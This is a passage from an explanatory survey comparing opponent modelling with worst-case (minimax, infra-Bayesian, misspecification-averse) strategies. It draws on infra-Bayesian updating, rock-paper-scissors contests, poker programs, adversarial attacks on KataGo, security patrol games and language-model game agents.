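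This approach replaces a single model with a class of models, which the designer has to choose. For some reasonable-looking classes, no agent can come close to the best possible payoff against every opponent in the class. In the prisoner's dilemma, even the class of opponents that remember only one round includes both one that always cooperates and the one described earlier that behaves like the grim opponent. The agent can tell them apart only by defecting, which permanently ends the second one's cooperation. The designer must therefore either leave one of them out or compare the agent only with what it could still earn after defecting.

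### Which uncertainty to average

An agent using restricted Nash response averages over whether its opponent model is right, and assumes the worst about how the opponent will play if the model is wrong. Credal sets extend this mix of averaging and worst-case reasoning to other kinds of uncertainty. A credal set is a set of probability distributions, and the agent values each action by its lowest expected payoff under any of them, rather than averaging the distributions into one.

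*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two slot machines. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process, possibly hostile, picks new probabilities within these ranges before every round. The agent is guaranteed an average of at least 0.3 from the first machine and 0.4 from the second, so it always chooses the second. It does this even if the first has been paying more, because past payouts may have been designed to mislead it. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the possible probabilities would also choose the second, but with some other priors it would choose the first.

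In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, an agent can assign probabilities to several hypotheses and average over them, while assuming the worst among the possibilities each hypothesis contains. For example, an agent might give 75% to its model of a rock-paper-scissors opponent and 25% to the hypothesis that the opponent could play anything. It then maximises the same quantity as a restricted Nash response with p at 0.75, so it plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds.

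Updating a credal set is harder than updating a single prior. If the agent applies Bayes' theorem to each distribution separately and then assumes the worst, it may abandon a good plan for no good reason. Suppose a guard knows that an attacker will come through the gate with probability 1/3 and otherwise over the wall or through a tunnel, but doesn't know how likely each of those two routes is. An alarm stops any attack through the tunnel. If the alarm stays silent, the guard must choose between defending the gate and the wall. The guard gets a payoff of 1 if the attack fails.

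Before the attack, the best plan is to guard the wall if the alarm stays silent. Together, the guard and the alarm then stop the 2/3 of attacks that don't come through the gate. Guarding the gate would stop only 1/3 in the worst case, when the attacker never uses the tunnel.

Suppose the alarm stays silent. If the attacker never uses the wall, the attack must be coming through the gate, so guarding the wall has a worst case of 0. Guarding the gate has a worst case of 1/3. A guard who updates each distribution separately therefore switches to the gate, even though the original plan already allowed for a silent alarm.

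Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by keeping a record of what the agent would have earned in the possibilities that it has ruled out. For each distribution,

new offset = old offset + expected payoff from the outcomes just ruled out.

The agent keeps the original probabilities of the remaining outcomes and adds the offset to their expected payoff. If the attacker never uses the wall, the offset is 2/3, because the tunnel had a probability of 2/3. If the attacker never uses the tunnel, the offset is 0.

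| After a silent alarm | Attacker never uses the tunnel | Attacker never uses the wall | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate updates: gate | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Separate updates: wall | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Infra-Bayesian: gate | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Infra-Bayesian: wall | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The guard now keeps to the original plan. In general, the agent also rescales the results, which doesn't change how it ranks its actions. If each hypothesis contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' theorem.

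Aryal and colleagues also let the distributions depend on the agent's policy, so the agent can represent an opponent that reads its program. In a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 1, their agent takes only the closed box if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. But the agent is given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance. An agent facing a real adversary would need a set of hypotheses about what the adversary can read and how it might respond.

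### The trap-bandit experiment

Aryal and colleagues tested how an infra-Bayesian agent learns with another pair of slot machines. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, these are the only payoffs. In a risky world, the agent also occasionally loses 1,000 when it plays the machine that pays more often.

The infra-Bayesian agent averages over which machine pays more often, but assumes the worst about whether the world is safe or risky. The researchers compared it with a greedy Bayesian agent, which has a prior over both questions and always picks the machine with the higher expected payoff. They measured regret against an agent that knows everything about the world.

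| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Each use of the trap in a risky world adds 9.6 to the regret. Judging by their regret, the infra-Bayesian agent typically used the trap once, while the Bayesian with the badly wrong prior typically used it more than 60 times. Thompson sampling with the same prior barely helped, with a median regret of 595.2. In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent gave up 0.4 in almost every round to avoid a trap that was usually absent.

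The Bayesian with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian in the risky worlds, so the infra-Bayesian's advantage there came from not relying on a bad prior. The prior had to be very bad for that advantage to appear. If an agent knows which machine pays more often and thinks the world is risky with probability s, it expects about 0.7 − 10s from that machine and 0.3 from the other, so it avoids the possible trap whenever s is above 4%. A Bayesian who expected 5% of worlds to be risky would have been cautious too, even though 5% is far from 99%.

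The infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses also always included the true world, so the experiment tests only what happens when an agent assigns the wrong probabilities to such a set. It doesn't test the harder problem that motivates infra-Bayesianism, in which none of the agent's hypotheses is true. Worst-case reasoning protects the agent only against possibilities in its set of hypotheses, so the designer still has to anticipate the trap and include it.

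### Caution that depends on how well the models fit

The infra-Bayesian agent stayed cautious in safe worlds however many rounds passed without a disaster. Lanzani (2022), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, describes an agent whose caution depends on how well its models have predicted the data so far. It has a prior over a set of models and updates it by Bayes' theorem, but it also suspects that all of them may be wrong. It values an action by

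average over models q of [ min over distributions p of ( expected payoff under p + KL(p, q) / λ ) ].

For each model, the agent imagines an opponent who changes the model's probabilities to lower the agent's payoff. A penalty based on the KL divergence between the changed probabilities and the model discourages large changes. A higher λ weakens this penalty and makes the agent more cautious. If λ is close to 0, the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian, and if λ is very large, it prepares for the worst outcome possible under its models.

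Suppose the agent wins matching pennies by matching, and under its only model the opponent shows heads 60% of the time. Showing heads is worth 0.2 to an ordinary Bayesian. With λ at 0.2, it is worth about 0.10, and its value is negative once λ exceeds 0.405. The agent then prefers to toss a coin, which has an expected payoff of 0 whichever side the opponent shows.

The agent sets λ by comparing its best model with the best explanation from a much broader set of distributions. It takes the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the data, then divides by the number of rounds and by a constant c. With c = 0.04, if the opponent really shows heads 57% of the time, λ settles at about 0.05 and the agent keeps showing heads. If the opponent is tossing a fair coin, λ settles at about 0.51 and the agent tosses a coin too.

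In a later version of the paper, Lanzani proves that this rule can meet two requirements in the long run:

- **Safety:** The agent's average payoff is at least close to what it could have guaranteed against every possible outcome, even if all its models are wrong.
- **No needless caution:** If one of its models is nearly right, the agent does almost as well as a Bayesian with a correct model could be sure of doing. Such a Bayesian may still fail to discover the best action if it never tries it.

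For any chosen margin of error and any decision problem, some value of c meets both requirements. If the agent's caution grows faster or slower than the average misfit of its models, it must fail one of the requirements in some problems. An agent whose caution grows too slowly ends up like the ordinary Bayesian in a Berk-Nash equilibrium, and one whose caution grows too fast ends up planning for the worst case even when its models are only slightly wrong. Lanzani notes that maximising expected utility without any concern that the models are wrong doesn't meet these requirements either.

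This rule would have helped the agent that lost 100 rounds of matching pennies while estimating the bias of a coin. None of the agent's models connected the opponent's moves to the agent's own, but the broader set includes distributions that depend on the agent's action, and one of them fits the opponent's moves perfectly. With c at 0.04, λ would have risen to about 17 within a few rounds, and the agent would have started choosing its moves by coin toss.

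But Lanzani's theorems assume that each action always has the same outcome probabilities, so the guarantee depends on the adversary not changing how it plays. An adversary can break this assumption by showing heads 60% of the time while the agent is tossing coins. The agent's models then fit well again, λ falls, and the agent goes back to showing heads. The adversary can then switch to tails. Lanzani finds that the agent can go through similar cycles even without an adversary, because a safe action can produce data that make a riskier one look trustworthy. The designer also has to choose the models, the broader set and the value of c.

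## Contests and experiments that compare the two approaches

Programmers and researchers have tested both approaches in contests, laboratory games and field trials. The results depend heavily on who the opponents were and what they could learn about the agent.

### The rock-paper-scissors contests

In 1999, Darse Billings, a researcher at the University of Alberta, organised a contest for programs that play rock-paper-scissors. His announcement, *RoShamBo Programming Competition* (Billings, 1999), set the length of each match at 1,000 rounds. A program had access to all the earlier moves in a match, but not to its opponent's identity or any record of earlier matches. The programs played each other and a standard set of programs that Billings called "dummy bots", some of them deliberately weak. For example, one always played rock, and another always played whatever beat its opponent's last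 move.

Entrants could not submit a program that chose uniformly at random. Billings told them they shouldn't want to, because such a program was sure to finish in the middle of the field. One of the two rankings added up each program's scores, which rewarded large wins against weak opponents. The other eliminated the lowest finishers in stages until only strong programs were left to play each other.

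Dan Egnor's program, Iocaine Powder, won both. A write-up quoted by Boing Boing reports that it came first in all 25 tournaments of the first kind and in all six sets of 25 tournaments of the second.

*Rock paper scissors algorithms* (2011) explains how Iocaine Powder works. The program starts with several simple predictors. One guesses at random, one counts the opponent's moves, and the others find the last time the recent sequence of moves occurred and check what came next. Each predictor can also be applied to the program's own past moves, so the same one might predict rock for the opponent and paper for the program. The program then turns each predictor into six candidate strategies by considering what the opponent might expect.

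| What the program assumes | Opponent's move | Program's move |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent plays as predicted | rock | paper |
| The opponent expects that paper | scissors | rock |
| The opponent expects that rock | paper | scissors |
| The opponent uses the same predictor and expects paper | scissors | rock |
| The opponent expects that rock | paper | scissors |
| The opponent expects that scissors | rock | paper |

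Another step after the third row would lead back to the first, and one after the sixth would lead back to the fourth. Six candidates therefore cover every depth of second-guessing, whereas the four-layer recursive model described earlier required solving up to 11,110 problems. This shortcut works because the best replies in rock-paper-scissors form a cycle of three, and few other games make recursive modelling this easy.

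Iocaine Powder tracks how well each candidate would have done so far and follows the one with the best record. One of its predictors guesses at random, so the program can fall back on random play when the others fail. It therefore isn't a pure example of opponent modelling. It chooses between models much as multiplicative weights chooses between experts, but it always follows the current leader, so it lacks that method's guarantee of low regret.

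Egnor had published Iocaine Powder's source code, so rivals could prepare for it before the second contest, in 2000. It still came third, according to Bédard-Couture and Kharma's *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm*. ICGA's *Roshambo* lists the winner as Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg, which extended Iocaine Powder's method with more predictors. But the rules made it difficult to target a particular program, because a rival first had to work out from the moves which program it was playing.

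Tim Dierks's Nostradamus, an unofficial entry in the first contest, showed why random bits have to be private. It worked out how the tournament's random number generator behaved and beat the uniform random player in every round. Billings congratulated Dierks but didn't let the program compete.

### A benchmark built from the contest programs

Lanctot and colleagues later collected 43 of these programs, including Iocaine Powder and Greenberg, and had every pair play 1,000 matches. They also tested several newer methods against the same programs. Each match has 1,000 rounds, and a player's score is its wins minus its losses. The table's last column shows the player's average loss per match to the program that did best against it.

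| Player | Average score | Worst average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 |
| Reinforcement learner trained on the 43 programs | 258 | 11 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255 | 5 |
| Language model | 201 | 46 |
| Low-regret learner with history experts | 165 | 16 |
| Low-regret learner without experts | 67 | 35 |
| Uniform random player | 0 | 1 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

The uniform random player came 27th of the 43 programs on average score and 17th on a combined measure that subtracts the worst loss from the average score. Billings's prediction was therefore about right for this field. The random player's worst loss of 1 is due to chance, because its expected score is 0 against every program.

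The two low-regret learners use the same algorithm, which is designed to keep regret low over every stretch of the game as well as the whole. The better one also has six experts that give very simple advice, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's last move. Adding them more than doubled the average score and halved the worst loss. This is encouraging evidence for giving weights to opponent models, although Greenberg, with its much larger set of predictors, still scored far more.

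The reinforcement learner had trained against the same programs it faced in the test, an advantage the contest programs lacked. Lanctot and colleagues used a related learner to measure the effect of this kind of advantage. It averaged about 220 a match when it trained and played against the whole field, but only 120 to 130 when it trained on 33 of the programs and played the other 10. The learner had picked up something general about how people write these programs, but much of its success came from knowing the particular opponents.

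High averages also depend on a few very weak opponents. The language model predicted the opponent's next move from the history and played whatever beat that move. It got two thirds of its total from six of the 43 programs and averaged 79 against the other 37.

Many of the programs adapted during a match, but none kept information about the agent from one match to the next. Lanctot and colleagues also trained eight reinforcement learners against each program separately, for millions of matches. The best learner won by an average of 420 a match, while the best existing program averaged 316. A program's good result against the best exploiter among the existing programs is therefore only weak evidence that it is safe.

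### When only the number of wins counts

RPSContest, an online contest that Byron Knoll started in 2011, ranks programs by the share of matches they win, regardless of margin. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, random play wins about 50% of its matches and ranks near the middle, while the top programs win 80% to 90%. When Bédard-Couture and Kharma studied the ranking in 2019, a program closely related to Iocaine Powder was second.

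This scoring makes it less important to exploit weak opponents fully. *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, a 2025 post by a former entrant, describes a cautious strategy that picks one of the opponent's past moves at random and plays whatever beats it. Against the lopsided player from earlier, who plays paper 60% of the time, the strategy plays scissors 60% of the time, paper 25% and rock 15%. It earns about 0.17 a round, half as much as the best response, but over 1,000 rounds that gives it a lead of about 168, more than enough to win almost every match.

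The post also notes that this strategy, like any that only counts moves, can't exploit an opponent that repeats rock, paper, scissors in order.

### Assuming a perfect opponent or a random one

A rock-paper-scissors program can learn about its opponent over 1,000 rounds, but a program playing a single board game may have to assume in advance how its opponent will play. *Paranoia versus Overconfidence in Imperfect-Information Games*, by Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian, compares two simple assumptions. The "paranoid" program assumes that the opponent will make the move that is worst for the program, and the "overconfident" program assumes that the opponent is equally likely to make any legal move.

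The two programs played each other at four games in which players can't see all their opponent's moves. Three were ten-move games, two artificial and one based on the board game kalah. In these, the researchers varied the share of moves that were hidden, and both programs searched to the end of the game. The fourth was kriegspiel, a form of chess in which neither player can see the other's pieces and a referee says whether each attempted move is legal. In kriegspiel the programs had 30 seconds a move and looked one, two or three moves ahead.

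In the two artificial games, the programs played equally well when every move was visible, and the overconfident program played better whenever some moves were hidden. It was also better in kalah, except in a few settings with few or no hidden moves. In kriegspiel, it was better for all nine combinations of search depths, with average scores between 0.08 and 0.28, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

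It does no harm to assume that the opponent moves at random when every move is visible. If the only results are wins and losses, a program that can force a win will win whatever the opponent does, so its average result against a random opponent is exactly 1. If it can't, at least one sequence of replies leads to a loss, and the average is below 1. A program that searches to the end and chooses the highest average will therefore take a forced win whenever one exists.

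When moves are hidden, the paranoid program considers every position that fits what it has seen and judges each move by its result in the worst one. One bad position among thousands is enough to rule out a good move. In kriegspiel, almost every move loses in some possible position, so all moves look equally bad and the program chooses at random. The guard whose actions all had the same worst case faced the same problem.

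This weakens the comparison, because if the paranoid program often played at random, the overconfident program's model of its opponent was often close to correct. A better test is how the two programs did against an earlier kriegspiel program by the same researchers.

| Moves ahead | Paranoid program's score | Overconfident program's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

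The overconfident program did clearly better when looking one or two moves ahead. At three moves, there was no clear difference, perhaps because both programs had time to sample only 67 possible positions on average, compared with 1,683 at one move.

The paranoid program was also more pessimistic than a minimax player. It assumed that the opponent knew its actual choice, whereas a minimax player assumes that the opponent knows only the probability of each choice. In matching pennies, the paranoid program would predict a loss in every round whether or not it chose at random, so it would have no reason to randomize. The experiment is therefore good evidence against worst-case planning without randomness, but it doesn't test minimax strategies. It doesn't test adaptation either, because none of the programs learned from earlier games.

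### Poker

Poker is a better test of minimax play, because researchers have built strong programs using each approach. Parker and colleagues give early examples: PsOpti and GS1 solved a simplified version of poker and played the full game with the resulting strategy, while Poki and Vexbot modelled their opponents.

The best-known milestones came from programs that approximated an equilibrium. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues announced Cepheus, which plays two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Even a perfect opponent would win an average of only about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand from it. In 2017, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em, winning an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands. Their six-player program, Pluribus, beat professionals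 in 2019.

The match against Libratus is especially informative because the professionals could adapt. They played for 20 days and compared notes in the evenings. Overnight, Libratus worked out better replies to the bet sizes they had used most often. It used their play to find gaps in its own strategy rather than to predict what they would do.

Programs that exploit their opponents have done well against weaker fields. The Annual Computer Poker Competition, like Billings's contest, ranked programs both by total winnings and by eliminating the weakest in stages. In 2013, Nolan Bard and colleagues described a limit hold'em program that chose among a few strategies prepared in advance, each meant to exploit a certain kind of opponent without taking too much risk. The program used an online learning algorithm to find which strategy was earning most, so it didn't have to estimate the opponent's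 probabilities for each situation. Bard and colleagues calculated that it would have won the 2011 event for total winnings.

An approximate equilibrium can still be very exploitable. Viliam Lisý and Bowling used a simple method to look for weaknesses in leading no-limit poker programs, and found that some would lose several times as much as a player who folded every hand. Those programs had done well in competitions because no opposing program searched for these weaknesses.

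Recent research has focused on exploiting opponents while limiting the risk, as Li and Huang's program does in Leduc hold'em. In full-size poker, approximating an equilibrium still has the stronger record against experts.

### Go programs and purpose-built opponents

In Go, both players can see the whole board, so a perfect player wouldn't need to randomise or predict its opponent. The strongest programs learn by playing against themselves, and when they look ahead they assume the opponent will choose moves much as they would.

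Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to beat one of these programs, KataGo. In results published in 2023, the adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is stronger than any human. It won by steering the game into unusual positions in which KataGo made serious mistakes, not by playing Go well. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. The adversary found these positions by using KataGo's own network to predict its replies, which gave it an almost perfect opponent model.

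KataGo's developers added examples of such positions to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: using a different type of neural network and training repeatedly against new adversaries. Some of the defences worked against the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Most of the new attacks were variations on the original, which suggests that the programs had learned to handle particular examples without correcting the underlying mistake.

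KataGo never had a minimax strategy, so these results don't count against such strategies. Self-play made it very strong in the positions it usually reached, but nobody had proved a limit on how badly it could do in others. Cepheus's designers, by contrast, calculated how much a perfect opponent could win against it.

### Security patrols

A security agency must often choose a patrol schedule that attackers can watch before they act. Researchers usually treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits first to a randomised schedule. If attackers were perfectly rational, the defender could calculate the best schedule from the payoffs alone. But people don't always pick the best target, so the defender has to decide whether to model their mistakes.

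In laboratory games, the approach that works better has changed with the quality of the model. A method called MATCH does not predict what attackers will do. If an attacker picks a target that is worse for the attacker, MATCH limits the defender's loss in proportion to what the attacker gives up. In early experiments, MATCH did better than the leading model of human attackers, even when that model had plenty of data.

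In 2013, Thanh Nguyen and colleagues tested a new model in which attackers weigh the reward, the penalty and the chance of capture in their own way, and pick more attractive targets more often. In 11,102 games with 547 people, schedules based on this model did significantly better than those from MATCH. Against security experts, they also did better than schedules designed for perfectly rational attackers, but their advantage over MATCH was smaller.

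Most of these players had little chance to adapt. Debarun Kar and colleagues ran a repeated version over several weeks in 2015, and earlier models did badly in the first rounds. Those models didn't allow for people returning to kinds of target where they had succeeded and avoiding those where they had failed. More data on the same few targets didn't solve the problem, because it was little help in predicting how people would react to targets they hadn't yet seen. Kar and colleagues' own model included these reactions and did better.

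Field trials have mainly tested the models' predictions. In wildlife parks in Uganda and Cambodia, rangers patrolled areas that a model had marked as high or low risk, and found more snares and other signs of poaching in the high-risk areas. This is evidence that poachers are predictable, but the trials didn't compare patrols based on the predictions with a worst-case schedule. Poachers may also move elsewhere once they notice the new patrols, and a short trial is unlikely to detect this.

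### Language-model agents

The language model in the rock-paper-scissors benchmark was Chinchilla, from 2022, which received only a short description of the game and the moves so far. Larger versions modelled opponents better. The smallest averaged 110 points a match and lost to Iocaine Powder by 323, while the largest averaged 201 and lost to it by 29.

More recent studies make the opponent model explicit. *Hypothetical Minds*, which Logan Cross and colleagues presented in 2025, has a language model write, in ordinary sentences, several hypotheses about another player's strategy. The agent uses each hypothesis to predict what the other player will do, and gives more weight to those that predict correctly. This resembles the scoring in Iocaine Powder, except that the agent writes its own predictors during the game. The agent did better than other language-model agents and reinforcement learners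 in competitive and cooperative games, including a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players collect their moves from a map. Checking and revising the hypotheses was important to its success.

Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) had language models play repeated games and found that GPT-4 was poor at taking turns with a partner when the two players preferred different outcomes. It coordinated better when asked to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

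Neither study settles whether an agent should model an adversary. Cross and colleagues tested their agent against opponents with fixed strategies that didn't learn from it, and compared the agent with other learning agents, not with a minimax strategy. Akata and colleagues found their improvement in a game where both players gain by coordinating, so the other player had no reason to make itself hard to predict.

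### How the conditions change the result

Which of the two approaches scores higher can depend on the opponents. In the rock-paper-scissors benchmark, the language model beat the 43 programs by an average of 201 points a match, but it lost to the ten best of them by an average of 8. The uniform random player has an expected score of 0 against either group. An agent that doesn't know which group it will face should therefore model its opponents if it has good reason to expect weak ones, and it needs a way to stop if they prove strong. Iocaine Powder could model its opponents and also stop doing so, which helps to explain why it won both of Billings's rankings.

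Repeated play makes modelling more useful because the agent can learn from the opponent's moves, but it can also give the opponent time to learn. In a 1,000-round match, an agent can choose at random for 100 rounds while it collects data, as Bédard-Couture and Kharma's program does, and then use the data in the remaining 900. An agent that acts only once has to rely on data about other people, as in the security experiments, or on a general assumption, as in Parker and colleagues' games.

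The hardest opponents are those that can study the agent in advance. The contest rules largely prevented this by keeping opponents anonymous, and most experiments with human attackers were too short to allow it. In Go, where an adversary could practise against a copy of the agent, even a program stronger than any human lost nearly every game. A good record in earlier contests is therefore little evidence that an agent will withstand this kind of opponent. Cepheus is safer because its designers measured its exploitability directly, but that calculation is often infeasible in larger games.
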